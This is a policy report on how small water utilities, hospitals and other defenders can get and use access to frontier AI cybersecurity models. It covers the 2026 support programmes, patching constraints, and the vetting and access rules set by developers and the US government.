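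| What to do | "Strengthen your defences and consider using AI." | "Disconnect that computer from the network, but don't erase it. Block office access to the login page, then change the password from a clean machine." |
| How certain it is | "We have high confidence in this assessment." | "We saw the attempts. We can't see whether any succeeded." |
| Who can help | "Visit our website." | "Call our investigator on this number. WaterISAC can confirm that this message is genuine." |

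A technician could start acting on the second message immediately. Before disconnecting anything, she would need to check that the pumps could run without it. The message doesn't name the attacker, reveal the jailbreak or include another customer's data, so most of the reasons for withholding information don't apply.

The developer might still have trouble identifying the victim. Attackers' prompts often contain internal network addresses, and many organisations use the same ones. A public web address, an email domain or the name of a stolen file could identify the utility. The technician might also mistake an urgent call from an unfamiliar AI company for a scam. If the developer agreed on a procedure with WaterISAC in advance, WaterISAC could call her instead.

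## Small utilities and hospitals: whether they can use what they are offered

Even a precise warning from an AI developer helps a water utility only if someone there can act on it. In 1990 the researchers Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced the term absorptive capacity for an organisation's ability to recognise useful outside information, take it in and apply it. They concluded that how much a company gains from other people's research depends largely on what it already knows. Doing its own research helps a company use research done elsewhere, and a company that stops may eventually fail to recognise useful new information.

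Few small water systems have any security work of their own to build on. To benefit from a free AI security tool, a system has to manage four tasks:

1. Notice the offer. The manager has to hear about it, believe it isn't a scam and apply.
2. Run the tool. Someone has to install it and connect it to the right machines.
3. Judge the result. If the tool reports 30 problems, someone has to decide which are real and which matter at this plant.
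4. Make the change. Someone has to alter a password, a firewall or a pump controller without interrupting the water supply.

A system that fails at any of these gets little from the tool, and making the tool free removes only the price.

### Staff and money

The United States has more than 50,000 community water systems, which supply homes, and 91% of them serve fewer than 10,000 people, according to The Record's *Water utilities group partners with DEF CON offshoot for Water Watch Center*. That is about 45,500 small systems. The country has about 150,000 water systems in total, counting those that supply places such as schools, factories and campgrounds.

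Some small utilities have almost no staff. Jake Braun runs DEF CON Franklin, a group of volunteer security experts that grew out of the DEF CON hacker conference. He told Cybersecurity Dive about a utility with two employees, one of whom also ran the town's Fourth of July parade.

A hypothetical water system that serves 3,000 people in 1,200 homes and charges each home $600 a year would have $720,000 to cover pipes, chemicals, electricity and wages. Hiring a security specialist for $150,000 a year would use 21% of that, or $125 per home. A system a tenth of the size would take in $72,000, less than half the cost of the specialist.

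The best evidence on whether small utilities can use free help comes from a Microsoft-sponsored training pilot, described in the Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*. The course covered basics such as passwords, software updates and suspicious emails, and participants could have a free coach. The institute hoped to enrol up to 200 small and medium-sized utilities over two years, but only 72 began the course and 43 finished. The institute designed it to take about six weeks, but most participants needed much longer.

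The utilities that dropped out did not explain why. In a survey with 57 responses, participants named obstacles that might stop them from acting on what they had learned. A lack of security staff was the most common, with 26 responses, followed by a lack of money with 24 and a lack of guidance with 13. Large utilities were no more likely to finish than small ones, so a shortage of time is not confined to the smallest utilities.

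Trust also affected whether utilities started and finished the course. The institute telephoned more than 1,000 utilities, but only a few of those started it. Water associations recruited most of the utilities that started, and more than half of their recruits finished, compared with a third of the rest.

These utilities had volunteered, so they were probably keener than most, and the course was easier than judging a list of software flaws. A programme that only gave small utilities a frontier model would therefore probably do worse than 43 out of 72.

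### Why operational technology gets patches slowly

Chris Grove of the industrial security firm Nozomi Networks told Axios that patching the computers that control equipment isn't as easy as running a software update (*Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos*, 2026). A pump controller runs all day, and installing new software usually means restarting it. A failed update is also more dangerous there than on an office computer, because a tank might overflow or the water might get the wrong dose of chlorine.

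Even large suppliers release faulty updates. Ee and Kraprayoon mention the CrowdStrike update that disrupted airports in 2024. A utility with one operator therefore has good reason to test each update before relying on it, but often has no spare controller to test it on.

Controllers also last a long time. Dragos points out that software in these environments stays in service much longer than office software. By the time someone finds a flaw, the manufacturer may have stopped writing patches for that model.

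### Five programmes launched in 2026

In late July, intruders got into more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, and about a dozen states soon reported similar activity, according to SiliconANGLE's *DEF CON hackers launch Water Watch Center to defend small water utilities* (2026). Officials suspected Iran but had not confirmed it. Greig (2026) reported in *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* that more than 100 water utilities had been breached by October. Five offers of help appeared between August and October.

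The National Rural Water Association (NRWA), which represents small water systems, opened the Water Watch Center with DEF CON Franklin on 7 August. Five security firms install monitoring software on a utility's network. When the software detects a possible attack or a weakness, the firm alerts the utility and sends a report. The utility then fixes the problem itself or asks for a volunteer's help. The firms also pass what they learn to the centre, which plans to remove identifying details and share it with WaterISAC.

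The White House followed on 31 August with Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot in Texas. Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026) lists 13 companies providing services, including Microsoft, Google and Dragos.

Three days later, OpenAI announced by far the largest sum in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). It committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its Daybreak security models, with training and technical support, and wants recipients to use it within six months. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* makes clear that the money is credit for OpenAI's own products. A utility can use it to have a model review old code, but not to hire anyone or replace a pump controller.

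Anthropic took a different approach in October. Its Critical Infrastructure Defense Program gives models, engineers and research on attackers to companies that already protect infrastructure, which look for and fix flaws in their customers' systems. Sabin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* that Anthropic did not specify who would pay for using the models or explain how its partners would install fixes without disrupting a plant.

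Later that month, Dragos, Accenture and the SANS Institute set up the Community Cyber Resilience Foundation. Dragos supplies software that identifies the devices on a utility's network and suggests ways to deal with their flaws. Accenture, a consultancy, installs and configures the software, and SANS trains the staff.

| Programme | What it gives | Who can get it | Who pays | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
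| Water Watch Center | Monitoring, advice | Water utilities serving under 10,000 people | Donors, through grants | Five security firms and volunteers, but the utility must respond to alerts |
| Project Watershed 250 | Security and AI tools | Texas water utilities short of resources | Free to utilities | 13 companies, overseen by the Texas Cyber Command |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | AI models, training, technical support | Essential services, local governments, small banks and others with few security resources | OpenAI, in credit | Mainly the recipient, with some hands-on help |
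| Critical Infrastructure Defense Program | AI models, engineers, research on attackers | Security and engineering firms, whose customers benefit | Not announced | The firms |
| Community Cyber Resilience Foundation | Software, hardware, installation, training | Up to 500 water, power and gas utilities with revenue under $100 million | The three founders, with $10 million | Accenture and Dragos, then the utility with support |

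Daybreak requires the most work from a small utility, because the utility's staff have to direct the model and deal with the findings. OpenAI acknowledges that access is useful only with training and support, and its pilot with MS-ISAC provides both along with the models. The foundation's members have less to do because Accenture does the installation, and the foundation sets no time limit on their access. If all 500 places fill, the foundation's budget comes to $20,000 per utility, which would not pay for much engineering if the support lasts for years.

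### How many have taken up the offers

By late November, nearly 100 utilities in 26 states had contacted the Water Watch Center, according to Industrial Cyber Brief's *Nearly 100 small water utilities seek free cybersecurity monitoring* (2026). Teale (2026), in *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*, puts the figure at more than 100. Geller (2026), in *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*, describes the centre as already helping utilities in those states, but only the first systems were under round-the-clock monitoring, and the centre doesn't appear to have said how many.

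The centre attracted a hundred utilities in 15 weeks, or about seven a week. That is about 0.2% of the 45,500 small systems, and roughly the number that intruders had breached by October. Braun wants to add tens of thousands, but at this pace signing up 20,000 would take more than 50 years. The pace could pick up, because new programmes often start slowly and the centre has begun with five firms to see whose approach works best. But sign-ups were this slow even though the service was free, came from the sector's own association and was available in the months after a wave of attacks.

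There is less to report about the others. When OpenAI announced its subsidy, 2,000 approved organisations were already using Daybreak, but the examples OpenAI gave were security companies, defence organisations and law enforcement. It also held a meeting of utilities from 40 states and the District of Columbia that together serve more than half of the US population, though large utilities could account for most of those people. None of the other four programmes appears to have published the number of small utilities it has helped.

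Small utilities in trouble can use an AI developer's help if it includes people to assist them. After the July attacks, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credit, along with technical assistance. OpenAI said teams used the support to check code and settings, develop patches and confirm that the fixes worked, while water service continued. It did not disclose how many utilities took part or how much of the work its own staff did.

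### Why access alone adds little

Ee and Kraprayoon argue that access is of little use to a utility or hospital that lacks suitable tools and staff to supervise them. They propose testing the tools first on digital twins, which are software replicas of a control system, so that a mistake can't affect the real plant.

They also think small organisations have got by with weak security because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. AI makes attacks cheaper, so a town of 2,000 people may become worth attacking for the first time.

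The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, similarly expects power plants and water utilities to lag because they often lack money, urgency and technical expertise (*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*). Free access to a model saves them some money but does not address their lack of urgency.

A model might supply some of the expertise. A technician who doesn't understand an alert can ask the model to explain it, at any hour and as often as she likes. This weakens the argument that access adds little, and may weaken it further as models improve. But Cohen and Levinthal's point about prior knowledge still applies. The model might advise her to block a kind of network traffic that outsiders could use to command her pumps. If a distant tank uses the same traffic to report its water level, blocking it could leave a pump running until the tank overflows. She will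 catch the mistake only if she knows how the tank reports its level, or if somebody has told the model.

The training pilot and Braun's two-employee utility both support Ee and Kraprayoon's argument. The design of most of the 2026 programmes also supports it, since they send people or services as well as software. Nobody appears to have tested the argument directly by giving some small utilities a model alone and others a model with an engineer, then counting the problems each group fixed.

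### When a supplier's fix is enough

The main reply is that small operators don't need to use these tools themselves, because their suppliers can find and patch flaws for them. CSIS adds that small organisations increasingly keep their data on cloud companies' servers, where they can expect the same protection as large corporations, although the connection to those servers may remain a weak point.

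How far the reply holds depends on who installs the fix.

| Equipment | Who installs the supplier's fix | What the utility has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Billing service in the cloud | The supplier | Nothing |
| Office computer with automatic updates | The computer | Restart it |
| Pump controller that the maker still supports | A technician | Test the fix and install it on each controller |
| Pump controller that the maker no longer supports | Nobody, as there is no fix | Isolate or replace it |

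The first two rows matter because intruders often start in the office network, as they did in Monterrey. Fixes for open-source programs also depend on overloaded maintainers, but once a fix ships in an automatic update, the utility has little to do.

Pump controllers are harder to patch. Suppose a utility has 12 pumping stations, and its controller manufacturer uses an AI model to find a serious flaw and write a patch. A technician has to drive to each station, save the controller's settings, switch the pump to manual control, install the patch, restore the settings and check the alarms. If each visit takes four hours, all 12 take 48 hours. If she can spare one visit a week, the last station gets its patch after 12 weeks and the average station after six and a half.

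The remaining stations are easier targets than before until she patches them, because attackers can learn about the flaw from the patch. If the manufacturer keeps using the model and publishes a new patch every two months, she will never finish installing one patch at all the stations before the next comes out.

She has a quicker option. If all 12 stations connect to the internet through one router, she can block outside connections there in an afternoon. That would keep out anyone scanning the internet for vulnerable controllers, but it would not stop an intruder already in the office network.

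Some of the worst weaknesses, such as default passwords, aren't software bugs that a supplier can find by scanning its code. In 2023, attackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The Israeli company Unitronics had sold that type of controller with the default password 1111. Unitronics then released an update that made users choose a new password, but owners had to install it themselves, and anyone able to do that could already have changed the password.

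Makers of this equipment also started late. In May, Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) reported that they felt overlooked when Anthropic chose the first Glasswing members. By then, hackers backed by Iran had attacked equipment made by Rockwell Automation. Dragos has since joined Glasswing, and Rockwell became a founding partner of Anthropic's October programme. Rockwell can now use a frontier model to look for flaws in its own controllers. That is probably the most useful thing such a model can do for a small utility that owns them, even if the utility takes 12 weeks to install the fix.

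### A hospital

Most hospitals have an IT department, so they can notice an offer and run a tool more easily than a utility with two employees. Their difficulty is managing what might be thousands of connected devices from dozens of manufacturers, including scanners and drug pumps that hospital staff may not be able to update.

The 2017 WannaCry attack, which used the leaked Windows exploit EternalBlue, hit hospitals in England even though a fix was available. Microsoft had released a patch about two months earlier, and the health service's technology agency had told hospitals to install it. The UK's National Audit Office later found that the attack had disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 health service trusts, the bodies that run its hospitals and other services. Staff cancelled thousands of appointments. Most of the infected machines ran a version of Windows that Microsoft still supported,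 so the free patch would have protected them. Some scanners ran an older version that only the manufacturer could update.

The WannaCry attack in 2017 disrupted a third of NHS trusts in England, even though Microsoft had already released a patch and a warning had gone out. Automatic updates have since become more common on office computers, but they are still not routine for medical devices, because a bad update to a drug pump could harm a patient.

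Hospitals also find it harder than water utilities to fall back on manual work. In recent years, attacks have forced dozens of US water utilities to take systems offline, operate by hand or suspend billing, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Cyber Threats Put Water Systems at Risk* (2026). Operators can often keep water flowing by turning valves by hand, but when a hospital switches to paper records, tests and treatment slow down.

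The US health research agency's patching programme deals with testing. Ee and Kraprayoon report that it brings together device makers, security experts and hospital IT staff, and that one team is building a digital twin of an entire hospital. If the twin works, a hospital could see whether a patch interferes with other equipment before any patient depends on it. Of the five programmes in the table, only OpenAI's clearly extends to hospitals, and there is no public count of how many have used it.

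### What would help small operators

Secure defaults from suppliers require the least of a small operator. If a controller won't work until its owner sets a password, nobody at the utility needs to read a warning about default passwords. Governments are starting to require more security from suppliers. Since 2023, US law has made manufacturers of new connected medical devices plan how they will find and patch flaws. From December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require most connected products to have secure default settings and, in most cases, at least five years of security updates. But these rules mainly improve new equipment, and a controller bought in 2015 may run until 2035.

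One US state gives small water systems updated control boxes that they can patch, along with firewalls, training and up to three years of support, according to *How One State Defends Its Drinking Water from Cyber Attacks*. After that, the utilities are supposed to manage alone. The new equipment will still work in the fourth year, but a utility that has not added staff may be no better at maintaining it than before.

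Managed services, like the Water Watch Center's monitoring, avoid that problem as long as somebody keeps paying. They are good at spotting trouble at night, when a two-person utility has nobody on duty, but weaker at fixing it. DEF CON Franklin has recruited 450 volunteers, or about one for every 100 small systems. If each system needed two eight-hour visits a year, every volunteer would have to work 1,600 hours a year, close to a full-time job.

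Shared staff could fill that gap. The federal government already funds "circuit riders", travelling advisers who help rural water systems with technical problems. A bill supported by the American Water Works Association (AWWA), which represents water utilities, would extend their work to cybersecurity. If one specialist costing $150,000 a year served 40 utilities, each utility's share would be $3,750. Covering all 45,500 small systems would take about 1,140 specialists and cost $171 million a year, so a sum equal to the face value of OpenAI's credit would pay for nearly six years. Each utility would get about 45 hours a year, including travel. That is slightly less time than the technician above needed to patch her 12 controllers once, but plenty to close off internet access and change passwords.

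The operator also already knows the circuit rider, which should help with the reluctance that the Cyber Readiness Institute encountered by phone. The main obstacle is finding over a thousand people who understand both security and water systems.

AI credits are easier to provide than people. Anthropic has a separate $15 million programme that offers smaller state and local governments up to $100,000 each in credits, according to StateScoop. OpenAI sells Daybreak Blue to verified government bodies at half price. These offers would be more useful if a circuit rider used the model on behalf of 40 utilities, because only one person would have to learn to use it and judge its answers.

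Donors can't pay for all this. Matching the foundation's $20,000 for every small water system would cost $910 million. Braun expects the Water Watch Center to fail unless the federal government eventually takes over the funding. He thinks Congress could do this by increasing the amount it already gives the NRWA. He has an obvious interest in federal funding, but the cost of covering every system supports his prediction.

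Mandates could create the urgency that CSIS finds missing. The US Environmental Protection Agency tried one in 2023, when it told states to check cybersecurity during routine inspections of water systems. Several states and both water associations challenged the rule in court, and the agency withdrew it that October. The NRWA has objected that federal rules would force utilities to raise their customers' bills. The AWWA now wants an independent body to write minimum requirements under the agency's supervision, which would give utilities more say over their own rules.

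A cheaper way to press utilities is to include security in the training that operators need to keep their licences. New York began giving wastewater operators four hours' credit for the Cyber Readiness Institute's course after one operator submitted a certificate and asked for credit. The state also offers grants to pay for the equipment that its security rules for water systems require. Without that money, a utility with two employees could meet a deadline only by neglecting something else.

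## Who counts as a defender, and who is left out

A small water utility is vital to the town it serves, but it may be in no position to guard a powerful hacking tool. The think tank that proposed differential access in 2025 therefore rated defenders on two separate qualities. Criticality is how much harm would follow if attackers disrupted the organisation. Maturity is how well it can secure an AI model and put it to use. Together they produce four groups:

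| Group | Criticality | Maturity | Examples | Priority for access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keystone defenders | High | High | Apple, Microsoft, large cloud companies, national cyber agencies | First |
| Low-maturity critical actors | High | Low | Power and water operators | First, with extra support |
| Force multipliers | Low | High | Security researchers | Second |
| Everyone else | Low | Low | Small businesses, the general public | None |

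The scheme gives high priority to critical organizations with immature cyber defenses, but it also requires moderate security and a record of resolving incidents, which would exclude many water utilities. Developers have mostly given access to the utilities' suppliers instead.

The choice also depends on how a developer measures criticality. If it counts the people an attack could affect, as Anthropic did in June, it will favour the maker of a popular database over the only hospital on an island, even though the hospital might matter more to the islanders.

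### The admission rules compared

Anthropic picked Glasswing's members itself, but its newer Cyber Verification Program takes applications, as does OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak. The June executive order added another category, the "trusted partners" who get access to a model after the government but before the public.

| | Glasswing | Cyber Verification Program | Daybreak | US trusted partners |
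|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Anthropic | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | OpenAI | The developer and the government |
| Criteria | Harm an attack on the member's software could do, plus security requirements | Identity, type of work, security controls, and proof of skill for higher tiers | Identity, risk, intended use, ability to strengthen wider security | None published |
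| Reasons for refusal | No published policy | A general list in October, since removed | Support staff cannot explain failed identity checks | No published policy |
| Second chance | No published procedure | Reapply after seven days | Another attempt in some cases | No published procedure |

None of the four has a published appeal to anyone outside the organisations that made the decision.

Applications have made access less dependent on connections. In the two months before June, organisations privately lobbied Anthropic for Mythos Preview, according to Axios. AppSec Santa (2026) published the account of a security researcher whose work Claude blocked one morning and whose application Anthropic approved that afternoon. One case doesn't show that approvals are usually this quick, but it does show that researchers could apply without contacts at the company.

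Rejected applicants learn little about why they failed. In October, Anthropic listed general grounds for refusal, such as work outside the programme's purpose or an identity it couldn't confirm. The current rules omit that list. Anthropic invites unsuccessful applicants to reapply with stronger evidence, which is difficult if they don't know what was weak. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed identity check or describe the checks behind it.

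OpenAI also says an error in its verification process led it to remove some individuals' access. The researchers who complained in August may have been among them. The company apologised but told those affected to reapply under its current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access.

Developers have a reason to be vague about why they reject applicants. If they told a criminal exactly which document they had identified as fake, he would forge a better one. But they could still tell an honest applicant whether the problem was her identity, her security arrangements or the kind of work she does.

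The US rules are the hardest to follow. Mondaq notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, and Just Security adds that it doesn't define the term. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes companies that want a status nobody outside the administration understands. When the government partly restored access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, it approved more than 100 organisations, many of them from Glasswing, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank. Glasswing had more than 200 members by then, so perhaps half had to wait until the government lifted the restrictions four days later.

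Officials may also influence the companies' own lists. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people who said the government had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* inferred that Glasswing and Daybreak would need explicit approval for their partners. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. Anthropic's October rules support part of CNBC's account, since the government helps review every application for the top tier, but they mention no such review for the lowest tier.

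### Six difficult applicants

An independent researcher can get Anthropic's Defense Access or OpenAI's Daybreak Blue after proving her identity. Neither company lets individuals apply for the tiers meant for writing exploits. She might get around this by forming a company. Anthropic accepts a recent credit in the CVE catalogue as evidence from a testing firm if the credit is in the firm's name. She would still need to meet the tier's security requirements, and Anthropic might refuse her. If it accepted her, she would have moved up a tier largely through paperwork, with no change in her skills.

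Anonymous open-source maintainers face a harder choice, because both companies require proof of identity and Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie. Maintainers could identify themselves to the developer and stay anonymous in public, but those who fear their own government may not want any company to hold their passport details. Waiving the check would be risky, though. In 2024, a developer discovered that a maintainer known as "Jia Tan" had hidden a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many versions of Linux. Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the project's trust, and nobody has publicly established who was behind the name. A maintainer's record of useful work is therefore weaker evidence of trustworthiness than it seems. Sending findings to anonymous maintainers, without letting them direct the model, gives them much of the benefit with less risk.

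A penetration-testing firm's work resembles an attacker's, but the firm can be easier to verify than a lone researcher because it has a registered business and often certified staff and past clients. For Red Team Access, Anthropic accepts several kinds of proof, including membership of FIRST, the association of incident-response teams. A company that hires outside testers can't share its own access with them, because Anthropic wants the testing firm to apply. These rules work less well for a firm that sells the flaws it finds to governments. Its technical work may be identical to a testing firm's, but the software's users stay exposed. In its October list, Anthropic at least addressed this difference by asking whom the work was ultimately for.

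A bank outside the United States might be the most important company in its country and still be too small for Glasswing. Suppose a Kenyan bank has five million customers. It could apply to Anthropic for Defense Access, but OpenAI can't approve applicants in regions where Daybreak is unavailable. If the bank wanted to stage test attacks on the system that moves money between banks, it would probably need Anthropic's top tier, and the US government would help review its application. A Kenyan regulator could reasonably object to a foreign government learning which parts of the payment system the bank considered weak enough to test.

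An intelligence agency may be both a country's best cyber defender and one of its most capable attackers. In 2025 a think tank classed both the NSA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as keystone defenders. The British centre is part of GCHQ, which also spies abroad, so a ban on agencies that attack would exclude the body that leads Britain's cyber defence. OpenAI asks applicants whether they are governments or work for one. In April it put government applicants through the same vetting as commercial customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

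Anthropic has a more useful condition for government teams that stage test attacks. They must confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. An agency that kept this promise could attack its own networks but not a foreign ministry's. But Anthropic would largely have to take the agency's word for this, and the US order has no similar condition for the NSA. In its October list, Anthropic was also wary of companies that mainly serve such agencies, so an NSA contractor could face more questions than the NSA.

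A rival AI company has its own models to protect, and rivalry alone doesn't seem to disqualify it. Google was one of Glasswing's launch partners even though its Gemini models compete directly with Claude. But Google also makes Android and Chrome and runs a large cloud service, so it would have been hard to leave out. A smaller AI company without such products has a weaker claim to access, and its rivals would worry that it might use a model's answers to train its own models. A scanning product that returns only results could help such a company while giving it much less material to train on.

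### Cybersecurity's kingmakers

In June, Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI cybersecurity's "kingmakers". Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but they now also need access to the best models, and the developers choose who gets it. Axios added that selective access helps the developers commercially because it lets them sell their most powerful models while keeping them from most potential attackers, at a time when both companies were considering going public.

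A head start of a few months can give a security firm an advantage that lasts for years. Suppose two firms compete for hospital contracts, and only the first has access to a restricted model. In a free trial, that firm finds 30 weaknesses in a hospital's network and its competitor finds 18. The hospital signs a three-year contract with the first firm. If such contracts come up for renewal evenly over time, a sixth of all hospitals will choose a supplier during a six-month head start. The second firm may get the same model in month seven, but it will have to wait for those hospitals' contracts to expire before it can compete for them.

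Companies already advertise their admission to verification programmes. Elisity, which sells software that divides networks into sections to contain intruders, announced that it was the first company in its market to publicise its place in Anthropic's programme. TechIntelPro makes a similar claim about MIND, a company that helps prevent data leaks, and tells customers that verification leads to more accurate detection. But Anthropic checks who an applicant is and how it will use the model, not whether the applicant's product works.

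Cloud companies can also gain because they sell the models as well as use them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude to their customers. A cloud company that learns early how to run a restricted model safely can have a service ready when the developer widens access.

Some partners also have financial ties to the developer. Four of Glasswing's 11 launch partners, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have invested in Anthropic or agreed to, and all four supply it with chips or computing power. Microsoft is also a large shareholder in OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new Trusted Access program gives Microsoft its most capable models* describes an agreement under which Microsoft gets those models for security work and helps protect OpenAI's systems in return. CNBC adds that both developers' lists have often included major customers. OpenAI warns that buying its products doesn't by itself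 guarantee access to Daybreak, but this doesn't rule out an advantage for large customers.

These ties are a reason for suspicion, but they don't show that Anthropic favoured its investors. In 2025, before Glasswing existed, the think tank's main table of keystone defenders listed six organisations or projects besides government agencies. All six became launch partners, if the Linux Foundation is counted as Linux. An outsider with no stake in Anthropic would therefore have chosen a similar group. This is weaker evidence about close decisions further down the list, such as which of two competing security firms to admit, where favouritism would be easiest to hide.

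Partners could also learn about flaws before their competitors did. Tech Jack Solutions, citing the trade publication Computing, reports that Glasswing's original terms stopped members from telling outsiders about the flaws they found. Critics said this left smaller companies without timely protection. Anthropic later let members share findings with outside security teams, open-source maintainers and the public. Some secrecy was necessary while the flaws had no patches, but a blanket ban could also keep a maintainer from learning about a flaw that only that maintainer could fix.

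Competition law offers excluded firms limited help. In the United States, a company can usually choose its customers, and courts rarely make it deal with a competitor. A complaint would be stronger if one developer had the only adequate model, but that would be hard to show now that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer vetted access. It would also be stronger if competing companies jointly decided whom to exclude, which could become a risk if more decisions move to joint bodies. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) advised companies to consider the competitive implications of the US framework before taking part.

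Government selection also creates opportunities for political favouritism. PBS quotes an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute who feared that officials could "weaponize" the policy against companies they were in conflict with, such as Anthropic. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the June approvals "opaque, almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. OpenAI complied with the government's request to limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers, but said that this shouldn't become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). None of this shows that officials made any decision for political reasons, but without published criteria they would find it hard to prove that they hadn't.

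### The case for starting with large companies

Developers can't vet everyone at once, so they have to choose whom to review first. Suppose a thorough review takes 15 hours and a developer has 20 reviewers, who each spend 30 hours a week on reviews. They can complete 40 reviews a week. At that rate, 100,000 applicants would take about 48 years, and Anthropic expects demand to be even greater.

Starting with the makers of widely used software also protects people who will never apply for access. If 1,000 hospitals use the same operating system, reviewing its maker takes 15 hours and reviewing all the hospitals takes 15,000, so it makes sense to review the maker first.

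This argument is a good defence of the choice of Glasswing's first members, but a weaker defence of how long everyone else waited. It also doesn't justify secrecy, because a developer short of reviewers can still publish its criteria and say which groups it will consider next. The argument is weakest for competing security firms. If two firms are equally trustworthy, admitting only one does little for public safety, and the developer could review them together and give both access on the same day.

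### Allies and international teams

Many early decisions favoured American organisations, but developers did not exclude allies. Glasswing's June additions reportedly included NATO. OpenAI briefed members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance in April. Cole (2026) reports in *What Is OpenAI Trusted Access for Cyber?* that OpenAI began offering GPT-5.5-Cyber to European organisations in May, and asks whether this would make Europe safer or more dependent on an American supplier. Techzine reports that OpenAI also considered supplying AI for NATO's unclassified networks. That would be a sale of office tools and wouldn't necessarily include a permissive security model.

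The suspension in June gave foreign members of Glasswing a strong reason to worry about dependence, and the August framework didn't settle what would happen in another suspension. Axios could not establish whether foreign governments would qualify as trusted partners. In October, Conner still listed as an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with those governments.

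Even a close ally's access can be uncertain. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get new models from either company to test, and that Anthropic had declined twice within a month. The institute published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, so any refusal by OpenAI did not last. The institute's findings help the British government decide how urgently to warn the organisations that guard networks, though the institute does not guard them itself.

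A rule based on nationality also divides teams within a single company. Suppose a software maker has security staff in Austin, Dublin and Singapore, and each office covers eight hours of the day. If only the Americans in Austin may use a model, the company has to respond to attacks without it for the other 16 hours. Even in Austin, a malware specialist who is an Indian citizen couldn't use it. The company could move work to its American staff, but they would have to cover nights as well as their own shift.

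Nationality may matter if a foreign government can force someone to hand over access. Anthropic's October list addressed that risk more precisely because it was based on the organisation's legal situation instead of its employees' nationality. A citizen of an allied country who works in Austin on a company laptop poses a very different risk from a company that must report flaws to a hostile government.

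### Proposals for fairer selection

Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, published a proposal for "Responsible Advanced Access", modelled on coordinated disclosure. Its authors want developers to stop deciding alone who gets early access, and ask five questions that a public framework should answer. The existing programmes answer some of them better than others:

1. Who is eligible? Anthropic and OpenAI publish criteria, and the US government doesn't.
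2. What must participants do? Both companies have rules on security and use. The authors would also require participants to share what they learn promptly.
3. In what order do organisations get access? Neither the companies nor the US order sets a timetable for widening access to everyone who qualifies.
4. Who brings the participants together? For the companies' programmes, mainly the developers. The authors suggest existing public-private bodies.
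5. Who sets the rules and enforces them? Each developer does so for its own programme, and can withdraw access from a member who breaks its policies.

All four authors work for Comcast, a large US internet provider that would probably qualify under their criteria. Their argument is still useful, especially the point that no single developer knows what equipment every industry depends on. A developer choosing partners from its own contacts could easily miss the maker of a controller used in thousands of pumping stations.

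But the five questions don't cover what happens to applicants who fail. A developer could answer all five and still refuse people without giving a reason or allowing an appeal. The questions also leave out the deadline, the part of coordinated disclosure that puts the most pressure on software makers. An equivalent for access would be a published date by which a developer must either widen a programme or explain the delay.

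*Giving Cyber Defenders First Access to Frontier AI Security Models*, by the software trade association BSA, calls for a voluntary, structured and transparent process that companies and governments agree on and that is aligned between countries. A consistent process would help the Kenyan bank, which now has to work out several sets of rules. BSA also wants the best tools to go first to the "most capable and impactful" defenders, a description that fits large software companies better than hospitals. It cites the partnership between the American and British AI testing bodies as a model. September reports that the British institute would miss new models suggest that such partnerships need firmer commitments from developers.

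Sector bodies could nominate members instead. The Aspen paper mentions Sector Coordinating Councils, through which companies in each critical industry organise their dealings with the government. A water council would know which suppliers small utilities rely on and could put forward a controller maker that Anthropic had never heard of. It might also favour its own members, who tend to be larger companies with staff to spare for meetings. Letting companies choose which of their rivals gets a valuable tool also invites competition complaints that a developer acting alone might avoid. The council could reduce both problems by ranking suppliers by how many utilities use their equipment, publishing the ranking, and leaving the final decision to someone who doesn't compete with the suppliers.

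Another approach is to reduce the need for direct access. OpenAI's partner programme lets approved security companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco build its cyber capabilities into their own products, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. This helps organisations without direct access, but it can hurt security firms left out of the programme, because a hospital that wants those capabilities has to buy from a company OpenAI approved. To avoid this, developers would need to open such programmes to every qualified security firm on similar terms.

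Publishing the US framework would be the simplest way to improve it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House in September to release it. The groups argue that secrecy favours the largest AI developers, because officials mostly left smaller and open-source companies out of the August preview. The government could publish its criteria for partners without revealing its classified test of hacking ability.

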